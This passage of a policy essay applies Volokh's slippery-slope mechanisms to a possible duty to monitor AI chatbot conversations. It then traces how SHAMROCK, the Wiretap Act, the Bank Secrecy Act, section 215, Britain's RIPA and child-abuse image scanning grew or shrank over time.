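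However, precedents can lose their limits as people repeat them. When the Supreme Court let the police record dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*, it reasoned that the numbers revealed little about a call, that callers had handed them over voluntarily, and that callers knew the phone company kept records because their bills listed long-distance calls. Volokh found that the last reason had disappeared from the debate by 2001, when Congress was considering allowing similar tracking of internet use. People on both sides argued about how similar phone and internet tracking were, but hardly anyone asked whether *Smith* had been right.

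A ruling on chatbots could lose its limits in the same way. Suppose a court upholds a duty to monitor AI conversations because the company's own system takes part in them. Lawyers in a later case about email might remember only that the court allowed scanning to prevent killings. Judges can reduce this risk by naming cases their reasoning does not cover, but Volokh warns that later judges may like the rule better than its limits.

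### Users who move to unmonitored services

Some people oppose a law but dislike seeing it openly ignored even more. Volokh illustrates this with marijuana, assuming that a change in the law needs 55% of the vote. At first, a strictly enforced ban would fail with 50%, but a mild ban would pass with 60%. Once people flout the mild ban, strict enforcement would pass with 60%, because 20% of voters would have preferred no ban but think an unenforced one is the worst option. The strict ban would then stay, because only 50% would vote to legalize marijuana again. In Volokh's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, another version works with a swing group of just 2%.

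A duty to monitor AI conversations would be easy to evade. A user who wanted privacy could run a model at home, switch to a foreign service, or talk to a friend on an encrypted app instead. Legislators could accept the evasion, repeal the duty, or extend it to messaging apps and people's own devices. Some voters who never wanted the duty might support extending it, since a law that catches only careless people can seem pointless.

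Volokh adds that a ban tends to drive law-abiding people out of an activity, so those who remain get less sympathy. If most people stayed with monitored chatbots, simply choosing an unmonitored one could start to look suspicious. William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition before it was enacted, partly because he thought a national ban would be difficult or impossible to enforce. Afterwards he was willing to uphold harsh enforcement, including wiretaps without a warrant.

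This mechanism hardly applies to monitoring that a company chooses to do. If users leave ChatGPT because OpenAI scans it, OpenAI loses customers, but nobody evades a law. ChatGPT has gained hundreds of millions of weekly users since OpenAI disclosed the scanning in August 2025, so users do not seem to be leaving in large numbers. Critics therefore have more reason to fear a legal duty to search conversations than a company's own rules, even if both lead to the same scanning at first.

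Volokh himself overlooked this kind of slope in an article defending red-light cameras. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their faces with floppy hats and large sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner instead. Volokh suggests that a law authorizing the cameras could rule out fining owners. A later legislature could repeal that rule, but the promise would have some moral and political weight. Canada's Bill C-34 has a similar limit, an exclusion for private messaging.

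### Demands for equal treatment

A compromise can also fail because people find it unfair. In Volokh's example, some voters would prefer the state to fund no private schools, but if it funds secular ones, they think it should fund religious ones too. They oppose vouchers at first, but once secular schools have them, they vote to include religious schools. Voters who wanted vouchers only for secular schools then regret their support.

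Suppose a legislature requires chatbot companies to report planned killings, and a year later a man messages a friend about his plan to kill someone and carries it out. The victim's family will ask why the law would have required an AI company to warn the police but not a messaging company. AI companies might ask the same thing, because the law burdens them and not their competitors. Someone who would prefer no scanning, but thinks any scanning should cover everyone, would now vote to scan messages.

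A demand for consistency can also extend legal protection, as it did for location data in *Chatrie*. Volokh describes how, in 1948, the Supreme Court extended strong free-speech protection from political advocacy to entertainment, largely because it saw no workable way to distinguish the two. The justices who first protected political advocacy may not have wanted this.

Whether treating AI chats and email alike leads to more monitoring or less depends partly on whether courts or legislators act first. If courts rule that chats deserve the same protection as email before legislators impose a duty to scan chats, people who want consistency can support that protection. If the duty comes first and works tolerably well, those people may find it easier to extend the duty to email than to repeal it.

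Monitoring can be kept from spreading beyond AI conversations if swing voters see a convincing difference between those conversations and other recorded speech. There is such a difference for requests for dangerous help, because the chatbot itself would be giving the help, but not for threats. A narrow duty to monitor requests for dangerous help should therefore be less likely to expand than a general duty to report threats, although assistants that read people's messages will make any such limit harder to administer. American courts probably wouldn't require legislatures to extend monitoring to other businesses, since they usually let legislatures treat businesses differently if there is any rational basis for it.

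### Getting used to being monitored

The mechanisms so far can work without changing anyone's opinion of monitoring, but critics often predict that people will come to accept it. Volokh thinks such acceptance can be reasonable. Most people haven't worked out when the police should be allowed to search, so they take the existing law as some evidence of what is proper, much as someone who knows little about peyote may suppose it is dangerous because Congress banned it.

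In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh offers conjectures, which he calls plausible but unproven, about when one decision changes people's attitudes toward the next. It should be more likely when a swing group has no strong views, when the question looks complicated, and when people trust the institution that decided it. Monitoring chatbots is complicated, but people have long had firm views about others reading their letters. They also have less reason to defer to a company's policy than to a law, particularly if they share Techdirt's suspicion that OpenAI scans chats to protect itself from lawsuits.

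Some American privacy scholars describe a more gradual process. They call small losses of privacy "privacy nicks". Each one seems too minor to resist, but many together do serious damage. A doorbell camera or a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face does little immediate harm, but people get used to such devices and compare the next one with them. Judges and legislators rely on people's expectations to decide what counts as a violation, so they come to permit more intrusion as people expect less privacy. On this view, strong privacy laws won't stop the process if they forbid only sudden, serious intrusions.

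People's reactions to new products provide some evidence for the idea. In 2013, the public was hostile to people who wore Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. When Meta and Ray-Ban later sold glasses with cameras, people were more excited than alarmed. Amazon's Ring sold nearly 400,000 doorbells in December 2019 and over 1.4 million in 2020, despite reports of data breaches and of cooperation with the police.

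These cases fit the theory, but they have other explanations. The later glasses may have been better products, and people buy doorbell cameras to watch their own front doors. Neither purchase shows that the buyer would let a company read their email. *Chatrie* counts against the claim that legal protection can only shrink, since the Supreme Court strengthened privacy protection for location data after people had spent many years carrying phones that track them.

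The theory usefully predicts that monitoring would expand gradually, because people resist abrupt intrusions. When newspapers revealed in 2020 that Clearview AI had collected about three billion face images from the internet, Facebook and Twitter demanded that it stop, and Canada's privacy commissioner later called its activities illegal. A law to scan everyone's email would probably meet the same resistance, but an assistant that reads email when its user asks, under the monitoring rules that already apply to chats, probably would not.

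An earlier step can also make a later one look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh cites, half of the participants choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one took the mid-range one. When others were also offered an expensive camera, 72% took the mid-range one. If companies already scan chats and someone proposes scanning everything on people's phones, scanning email becomes the middle option. Advocates of phone scanning then make email scanning more likely, even if their own proposal fails.

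People may also approve of monitoring because they misjudge its results. The news covers arrests like the one in Florida, but not the questions users decided not to ask. If violence falls for other reasons, supporters may credit the scanning and call for more. Volokh proposes agreeing on how to measure the results before the policy starts, while its opponents still have bargaining power. Bill C-34 would have companies publish how often they notify the police, which is a start, but the clause does not cover how many of those warnings proved false.

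### Small changes

Voters have little time for politics and spend it on large proposals. They tend to ignore a minor change or trust whichever experts support it. Journalists also lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Volokh argues that a series of steps can therefore pass when the whole package would have failed, especially if a committed minority wants each step and the majority barely cares. The mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons, openly described this strategy. She said the change had to come one step at a time, and that by the time people had "woken up" it would have gone further than most Americans wanted.

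This mechanism suits discretionary monitoring well because a company can change its rules without a vote. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referrals and added alerts to a trusted contact within a few months of each other, and each change had a sympathetic purpose. Few users will read the next privacy policy update, and the company may not have to change its policy if an AI product begins to cover another kind of record.

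Small steps can provoke strong opposition, though. Volokh notes in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* that where people oppose even tiny tax increases, a government may find it easier to raise a tax from 20% to 40% at once than in ten steps of two percentage points. Journalists may also cover small changes heavily when people already care about the subject. OpenAI's single paragraph of August 2025, for example, caused an uproar.

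Groups such as EFF and the ACLU can sustain this attention by treating every small extension as important. Volokh defends a version of this approach, a presumption against even minor steps that supporters can overcome by showing that a step does a lot of good or is unlikely to lead to further steps. But groups that do this can look extreme, and they will sometimes oppose a measure that would have saved lives and led to nothing worse.

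### Political momentum

Legislators rarely know how many votes they would lose by opposing a campaign, so they judge its strength by whether it has been winning. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill on gun control in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the vote had broken the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress. Supporters of stricter controls expected more victories because other legislators would be less afraid of the lobby. Volokh distinguishes this from a change in attitudes, since the legislators may not think any better of the policy.

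A law requiring AI companies to report threats could lead to a similar law for email. Legislators would see that technology companies and privacy groups had fought the first law and lost, and might expect them to lose again. A new law can also give people a stake in expanding it. Under Bill C-34, for example, Canada would have a Digital Safety Commission whose staff might come to want wider powers. Firms that sold scanning software would also want more customers.

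In Canada, the Senate recently defeated the encryption amendment to Bill C-22, which makes the privacy side look weak. But when the government wrote Bill C-34, it left out a duty to call the police, and that may discourage others from asking for more.

Volokh suggests that opponents can prevent momentum by bundling measures so that each side wins something. For example, a legislature might combine a narrow reporting duty for AI companies with a firm warrant requirement for chats, email and documents. Legislators could not then see the vote as a victory for either side. Opponents can also look at who is proposing a measure and whether they have said they want further measures, although Volokh concedes that this could make political debate more hostile.

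Political momentum can also reverse, as it did with Prohibition. By 1919, over two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the state legislatures had backed Prohibition, and its supporters seemed unbeatable. Four years later New York repealed its own prohibition law, and opponents elsewhere began to think they could end the national ban.

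## How five surveillance powers changed after they were introduced

The critics' fourth premise is that governments introduce surveillance powers for one purpose and end up using them for others. Four American powers and one British one all grew, though not always in the way critics predict, and three later shrank. People know about these five partly because they grew, so these cases can show how a power spreads but not how often powers do.

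Officials can use a power for new purposes, apply it to new kinds of records or speech, or share it with more agencies. Such changes don't prove a slippery slope, because the same war or crime wave might have produced the later power without the earlier one. The critics' case is stronger if the later use relied on records, equipment or legal permission that the earlier power supplied, and weaker if officials were already doing the same thing before the law allowed it.

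### Project SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, American military censors had access to every international telegram. In August 1945, with censorship about to end, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies for continued access to foreign governments' messages. The arrangement they made, codenamed SHAMROCK, lasted thirty years. The fullest account is *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), by the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate.

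ITT refused at first. Western Union agreed, so the Army's men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. The companies' lawyers advised against taking part, and the executives wanted the Attorney General's protection. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year, his office tried to get Congress to change the law. A Senate committee approved an amendment in a closed session, but the Defense Department did not want an open debate, and the bill apparently never reached the Senate floor.

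The original understanding was that the government would pick out only foreign traffic. For years the telegrams came on microfilm and punched paper tape, and witnesses told the Church Committee that there were probably too many to select by content. Then RCA Global began storing its messages on magnetic tape. By 1964 the National Security Agency (NSA), which had inherited the project, could sort the tapes by computer and pull out telegrams that named particular Americans. NSA did not need a new agreement with the companies to do this. They never asked what it was doing with their customers' telegrams, and it never told them.

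NSA searched phone calls and other intercepted traffic, as well as telegrams, for names on "watch lists" that other agencies sent it.

| From | Which Americans were on the lists | Purpose | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | People and firms dealing with Cuba; possible threats to the president | Counterintelligence and protection | Occasional requests |
| 1967 | Civil rights and antiwar activists | Finding foreign influence on protests | About 1,200 names by 1973 |
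| 1970 | Suspected drug traffickers | Drug enforcement | 450 names |

The Secret Service first used the lists to learn of threats to the president. It later reasoned that keeping officials safe also required information about demonstrations, and it submitted the names of about 180 American activists and groups that it did not consider a direct threat. The federal drug bureau wanted to hear calls from New York phone booths to South America but thought it could not legally tap the booths, so NSA monitored the international circuits for it. Those circuits carried calls from cities all over the United States.

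The lists of activists produced about 2,000 reports, but the Church Committee found no evidence that foreigners had significant control over the protest movements. The intercepted messages included a discussion of a peace concert and a correspondent's report to his magazine. The lists peaked at 600 American names in early 1973. That autumn, after Attorney General Elliot Richardson called the practice legally questionable, NSA stopped accepting Americans' names. In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The Secretary of Defense ended the program on May 15, 1975.

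SHAMROCK is the strongest of the five cases for the critics. The NSA could search telegrams for protesters' names because the companies were already handing the telegrams over for another reason. But the FBI and CIA had their own programmes against protesters, so without SHAMROCK the government would still have watched these people, though probably not through their telegrams.

Even so, SHAMROCK stayed within some limits. The Church Committee found no evidence that NSA ever received domestic telegrams. In 1970, intelligence chiefs discussed letting the FBI take over the project to learn more about unrest at home, but the FBI did not want it and NSA feared the change would harm its relationship with the companies.

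### The 1978 Act and Section 702

The Committee's findings led Congress to pass the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, as Democracy Now! recounts. Under the Act, the government generally needs an order from a special court before it can wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. To get the order, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

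In 2008 Congress created a large exception, Section 702. It lets intelligence agencies collect from American companies the calls, emails and internet messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The court approves the rules once a year. If a target writes to an American, the agencies get that message too. Unlike SHAMROCK, Section 702 has a statutory basis and court supervision, and it bars agencies from targeting Americans. But it covers almost every kind of electronic message, while SHAMROCK covered only telegrams. It would presumably also cover a foreign target's chats with an American chatbot.

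Section 702 has since grown from 129,080 targets, apparently in 2017, to 349,823 in 2025. The first figure is from HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and the second is from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The program's purposes have also widened. In 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the court approved collection for that purpose. In 1970 the drug bureau had needed an informal favour from NSA for such collection.

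Congress and the FBI have also tightened the rules on searching the collected messages for information about Americans. The number of these searches by the FBI fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law and largely stopped the FBI from searching the messages solely for evidence of ordinary crimes. The FBI still doesn't need a warrant for permitted searches.

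Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* notes that lawmakers have generally used renewals to change the law. On June 12, 2026, they missed the deadline and the section lapsed. Collection continues because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, calculates that it can run until March 2027. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill. The government says Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing (Michigan Public, 2026), which helps to explain why so few politicians want it to end for good.

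It is hard to say that SHAMROCK led to Section 702, because the agencies had wanted foreign messages since the war, and by 2008 much of the world's email passed through American companies. The scandal in between mostly affected the conditions on collection. Congress accepted collection on an enormous scale, but required court approval, published figures and regular votes.

### Wiretaps since 1968

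The limits in the Wiretap Act of 1968 have lasted longer than any of the others discussed here. Congress passed the Act the year after *Katz*, the case that brought wiretapping under the Fourth Amendment. Supporters presented it mainly as a way to fight organized crime. The Act made most wiretapping a crime but allowed the police to do it with a judge's order when investigating certain serious offences. To get an order, the police must show probable cause and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. They must also try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations, and an order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it.

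Congress has lengthened the list of offences many times, adding terrorism and computer fraud in 2001 and price-fixing in 2006. Wiretaps have mainly targeted drug offences. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* shows that drugs were the most serious offence in 79% of applications in 2015 and 51% in 2025.

The Act has also spread to other kinds of speech. The 1968 law covered telephone calls and spoken conversations, and in 1986 Congress added email and other electronic messages. In 1994 it required phone companies to build networks that the police could tap, and regulators extended this requirement to broadband and internet calls in 2005. This expansion resembles the spread that critics of AI monitoring fear, from one kind of speech to nearly all the others, but it also extended legal protection. Since 1986, intercepting an email in transit without an order or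 another legal exception has been a crime, and the police need a judge's approval for each wiretap.

Courts authorized 174 wiretaps in 1968, when the Act had been in force for only half a year and the federal government declined to use it. They authorized 1,773 in 2005, according to Hibbitts (2006), in *2005 Wiretap Report [AOUSC]*. The number reached 4,148 in 2015 and fell to 1,735 in 2025, slightly below the 2005 figure, although the US population had grown by more than 40 million since then. The official count excludes intelligence surveillance under FISA.

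These figures exaggerate the decline in some ways. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the fall in 2025 to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before. A single order can also cover a lot of speech, and one wiretap in a California murder investigation captured 298,626 messages in 90 days. Police can often get stored messages with an ordinary search warrant, so fewer wiretaps don't necessarily mean that they read less.

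Judges hardly ever refuse a wiretap application. The Washington Times (2016) quotes the official report for 2015, which recorded no denials. This could mean that prosecutors apply only when they have a good case, or that judges approve too readily. Either way, the rule probably keeps numbers down mainly by making each wiretap laborious. The average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025. If language models take over the listening, the police may be able to afford more wiretaps without any change in the law.

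The Act probably caused little of the growth. American police were tapping phones long before 1968, often illegally, and the later rise came largely from the campaign against drugs. Congress added email because people had started using it. Without the Act, the police would still have wanted to wiretap drug dealers, and they might have had to meet fewer conditions.

### The Bank Secrecy Act since 1970

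The Bank Secrecy Act concerns payments, not speech, but it shows what can happen when private companies have to report on their customers. Congress passed the Act in 1970 because it was worried about secret foreign accounts, tax evasion and organized crime. The Act let the Treasury require banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000.

The $10,000 threshold has not changed since the early 1970s, when that sum bought about as much as $80,000 does now. Inflation has therefore widened the power a little every year without any official having to ask, and a rule meant for very large cash payments now covers the sale of a used car. An information sheet from the IRS (2026), the US tax agency, examines how a $20,000 threshold would affect investigations. After inflation, that would still be only about a quarter of the original level.

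The Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974. Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but warned that a significant extension would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Two years later, in *Miller*, the Court removed constitutional protection from bank records of a kind that the Bank Secrecy Act required banks to keep. The Act had therefore helped to create records that the ruling made easy for the government to obtain.

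In 1992, Congress extended the law to let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions as well as large ones. A bank can report every cash deposit over $10,000 without judging the customer, but it has to look for suspicious activity in order to report it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress required many more financial businesses to run anti-money-laundering programmes, and the government can fine those that monitor too little. A bank must not tell customers that it has reported them.

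A duty to report therefore became something close to a duty to search. Of the five powers, this is the clearest precedent for the fear that a modest legal duty on companies will lead them to monitor everyone. The change took about thirty years and required Congress to legislate more than once.

Banks filed roughly 80,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1997, the first full year. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Much of the increase came from requiring more kinds of business to file. Financial institutions also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in 2025, little changed from 20.6 million in 2022.

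The reports are now used for much more than catching tax evaders and gangsters. FinCEN lists their use against drug cartels, terrorism, Iranian oil smuggling, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Its search tool is open to 464 federal, state and local agencies. Officials made more than 63.9 million searches in 2025, including those by federal agencies with a more direct connection to the data.

Investigators find the reports useful. A report from a bank or business started 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in 2025. The FBI arrested 5,957 people that year with some link to the reports, though the reports did not necessarily lead to the arrests. These figures do not show how many reports concerned people who had done nothing wrong. Most of the reports probably led to no arrest, since there were millions of suspicious-activity reports and only thousands of arrests.

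Even without the 1970 Act, the government would surely have wanted to know about terrorists' money after September 2001. The international network of financial intelligence units now has 182 members, so many countries have seen the same need, though the United States did a good deal to persuade them. But the Act made expansion easier, because Congress could add new crimes and new types of business to rules that banks already followed. This is close to Volokh's example of street cameras, in which the first purchase makes the next step cheap.

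In 56 years, the Act has spread to casinos, money transmitters and many new crimes, but it has not come to require scanning customers' letters or calls. That is the main weakness of this precedent for critics who fear the monitoring of all speech. A report may describe what a customer said to a cashier, but the reporting duty is still about money.

### Phone records under section 215, 2001 to 2019

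Section 215 of the Patriot Act greatly widened a modest power to obtain records. According to ODNI, a 1998 law let intelligence investigators get records from hotels, storage facilities, car-rental firms and carriers such as airlines. They had to give specific reasons to believe that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress let investigators seek "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. At the time, the public mostly debated whether the FBI would look up what particular people had borrowed from libraries.

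In 2006 the FISA court accepted a much broader reading. The government argued that all call records were relevant because it needed everybody's to find the few that belonged to terrorists. According to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, the government then collected the full call records of every customer of the largest phone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

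To defend the programme, the government and judges on the FISA court relied on *Smith v. Maryland*. They used the Supreme Court's reasoning about one robbery suspect's phone to justify collecting almost everyone's call records. This is the clearest example in the five histories of a precedent being extended beyond the limits of its original case.

But the bulk collection began before the government relied on section 215. President George W. Bush authorized it in October 2001, claiming he had the power to do so himself, and the government moved it under section 215 only in 2006, after newspapers began to report on warrantless surveillance. Without section 215, the government would have had to stop, find another law or carry on without one. Instead, it used the section's vague wording to justify the programme legally for another nine years.

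The programme shrank after Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that the programme lacked an adequate basis in law. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015, and a few weeks later Congress banned bulk collection under section 215.

Congress also created a narrower programme as a concession to the intelligence agencies. The NSA could ask for the call records of a suspect, the suspect's contacts and those contacts' contacts. In 2017 the government still collected more than 534 million call records, including duplicates, although it had only 40 targets.

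The programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports from 2015 to 2019, according to the Board's review as summarized in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020). Only two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. NSA suspended the programme in 2019 and deleted the records, and the authority for it expired in March 2020.

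The broad version of section 215 expired at the same time, except for investigations and offences that had already begun. In 2025 the government obtained three business-records orders under what remained of the power, according to ODNI. It collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers through those orders, which is a lot for three targets but far from the whole country. Government agencies probably now get some of this data in other ways. They can buy personal data from commercial brokers, a practice that civil-liberties groups are asking Congress to stop.

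Expiry dates worked better here than they have for Section 702. NSA had already given up the programme, which had found almost nothing, so few people in government had a strong reason to save it. Section 702, by contrast, supplies much of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

### Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000

The British government presented the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act as a way to put existing practices under legal rules before the Human Rights Act came into force in October 2000. Ministers also said that the police and intelligence agencies needed to keep up with criminals who used mobile phones and the internet.

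The Act set different rules for different powers. Only a few agencies could intercept the content of calls and emails, and they needed a warrant from a minister. More bodies could obtain communications data, such as who owned a phone number or which numbers it had called. Officials from a long list of public bodies, including local councils, could use "directed surveillance", which means secretly watching someone outside their home as part of an investigation. A senior official in the same organization could approve it.

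At first, mainly the police, the intelligence agencies, and customs and tax investigators could get communications data. In 2002 the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, proposed giving access to many other bodies, including every council. Newspapers called it a "snooper's charter", and Blunkett withdrew the plan within days. A more limited version passed in late 2003. It let councils get information such as subscribers' names and itemized bills when investigating crime, but not data showing a phone's location. This did not require a new Act, because ministers could add organizations through a much shorter procedure.

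Councils later used their powers for matters few people would associate with serious crime. In 2008 officials from Poole, on the south coast of England, secretly watched Jenny Paton and her family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The family did live there. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that Poole had acted unlawfully. Other councils used covert surveillance against litterers and people who let their dogs foul the pavement.

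Hundreds of councils had gained the power to request communications data, but most hardly used it. In 2007 public authorities made 519,260 such requests, according to the commissioner who oversaw the system. Councils made 1,707 of them, or about one in 300.

Parliament restricted councils' use of directed surveillance in 2012. Since that November, councils have needed a magistrate's approval and may use it only to investigate offences that carry a possible prison sentence of at least six months, or the sale of alcohol or tobacco to children. Public bodies outside law enforcement, including councils and government departments, authorized directed surveillance nearly 10,000 times in 2008–09 and a little over 2,000 times in 2014–15. The number had started to fall before the new rules, probably because of the bad publicity.

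The Act probably did not cause the dog-fouling investigations. Council officials could follow people in public before 2000, and nobody counted how often they did. Putting the practice into a statute made it visible and may have made it seem more respectable to council managers. The Act did more to spread access to communications data, because ministers could easily add to the list of organizations allowed to obtain it.

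Britain's reversal in 2012 applied mainly to councils, which lost some of their freedom. National agencies later gained new powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced much of the earlier law and let the government require internet companies to keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer connected to. It also required a judge as well as a minister to approve interception warrants, and it barred councils from accessing the new internet records.

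### What grew and what did not

| Power | Wider purposes | Wider kinds of content | More agencies | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Yes, from foreign governments' messages to protesters and drugs | No, it stayed with international telegrams | Yes, the FBI, CIA, Secret Service and others received results | Ended in 1975; the 1978 Act required court orders; Section 702 allowed broad collection from 2008 |
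| Wiretap Act | Yes, the list of crimes grew | Yes, from calls and spoken conversations to email and other messages | Somewhat, as more states passed their own laws | None in law; orders fell 58% from 2015 to 2025 |
| Bank Secrecy Act | Yes, from tax evasion and organized crime to terrorism, fraud and child exploitation | More kinds of financial information, but not communications | Yes, 464 agencies can now search the reports | None of any size |
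| Section 215 | Little, it stayed mainly with terrorism and espionage | Yes, from a few business records to nearly all call records, but not content | Little | Bulk collection banned in 2015; replacement stopped in 2019; broad power mostly expired in 2020 |
| British 2000 Act | Yes in practice, down to school places and litter | No for councils, which never gained access to content | Yes, councils gained access to communications data | Council powers cut in 2012; national powers widened in 2016 |

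The most common kind of growth was use for new purposes, which happened with four of the five powers. Three of the powers also spread to many more agencies. Both kinds of growth take little effort because the records already exist and another official only has to ask for them. If AI monitoring follows the same pattern, companies and governments will first look for more things in AI conversations and give more people access to the results.

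Powers less often expand from one kind of speech to another. Of the five, only the Wiretap Act went from covering one or two kinds of speech to covering nearly all kinds, and it applies to suspects one at a time, with a judge's order. If Section 702 counts as a successor to SHAMROCK, then foreign-intelligence collection expanded similarly, from telegrams to almost all electronic messages. Section 702 collection has hundreds of thousands of targets, but they must be foreigners abroad, and no judge approves them individually.

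None of the five powers led a government to monitor the content of everything its own people wrote and said. Section 215 and the Bank Secrecy Act covered nearly everyone, but they dealt with call records and payments. This is evidence against the strict version of the critics' argument, but cost may be part of the explanation. Computers could sort telegrams in 1964 and phone numbers in the 2000s, but before language models nobody could have afforded to examine everything people wrote and said. In the SHAMROCK case, a change in storage technology was enough to turn a narrow arrangement into a broad one.

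The cutbacks all came during or after outside scrutiny. SHAMROCK ended as Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies, bulk phone collection ended after Snowden's leak, and British councils lost powers after newspapers wrote about families and dog owners. The public learned about SHAMROCK after thirty years, the full extent of the phone-records programme after nearly twelve, and Poole after only a few months. Congress has never seriously cut back the Bank Secrecy Act, which has never had a comparable scandal, perhaps because banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. AI companies do not promise to tell users about a referral either.

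## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Email and messaging companies report on what their customers send each other, as banks report on payments, and some scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The companies began scanning voluntarily, and legislators have since tried to make them do more. Their scanning is therefore the closest precedent for monitoring AI conversations.

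### Matching known images and judging new ones

The older way to find abuse images is to compare each file with a list of images that people have already identified. Software turns a picture into a hash, a string of numbers used to identify it, and checks whether that hash matches one from the list. A simple hash such as MD5 changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, measures how light and dark areas vary across a shrunken copy of the picture, so it can still recognize an image after someone has resized it or saved it in another format.

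This software detects copies of listed files without analyzing what they show, so its results depend on which files are listed. The main American list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

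New images are not on any list, so companies look for them with classifiers, which learn from examples and estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Some companies also try to detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse the child. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives error rates for some of the companies that scan messages in the EU.

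| Company | What the figures cover | What counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Fingerprint matching | A flag that a human reviewer did not confirm | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
| Meta | All methods together | An action that Meta reversed after an appeal | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| Yubo | New images and grooming | A flag on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

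Meta's figures probably understate its errors, because they leave out users who never appealed. Microsoft told the Commission that it did not have enough data to calculate an error rate.

All these percentages are shares of what the companies flagged or acted on. When a company scans everyone, the share of innocent files that the software flags also matters. A company can lower that share, but the software will then usually miss more abuse. EDRi (2024), a network of European digital-rights groups, cites a journalist's finding that a classifier made by the American non-profit Thorn missed one abusive item in five at the settings that produced 0.1% false positives.

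Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. If 0.1% means one wrong flag for every 1,000 innocent items, a classifier with those settings would have caught about 21,000 of the 26,000 and wrongly flagged about 9.6 million other items, or more than 400 wrong flags for each right one. The true ratio could be lower, since Microsoft may have missed abuse that a classifier would find. Still, the number of wrong flags helps explain why companies mostly use fingerprints to scan in bulk.

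### The American duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, which makes the reports available to the police. The section expressly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material.

The Ninth Circuit distinguished reporting from searching in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Rosenow, who had been convicted of child-exploitation offences, argued that Yahoo and Facebook had in effect searched his accounts for the government. As de Mello Barreto explains, the Fourth Amendment covers a private company's search only if the government encouraged it or took part to a sufficient degree. Rosenow lost because companies are "free to choose not to search their users' data".

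This gives the government a practical reason to keep searching voluntary. If Congress ordered companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf and that courts should exclude the evidence, and prosecutors might lose cases they now win. The American limit has probably lasted partly because the police benefit from it too.

Companies have used their freedom not to scan messages for abuse material. De Mello Barreto notes that Meta reports such material from public Facebook feeds but cannot detect it in WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message.

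In 2024, however, Congress widened what companies must report. The REPORT Act added the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, and raised the maximum fines for failing to report, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports about trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Reports about enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, more than two and a half times as many as in 2024. Enticement happens largely in words, so a duty that began with pictures now also covers what people write to each other. Critics can fairly say that the duty has spread, though companies still don't have to search for these crimes.

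The total number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began to combine reports about the same viral material, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. In 2025 there were 21.3 million, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of them.

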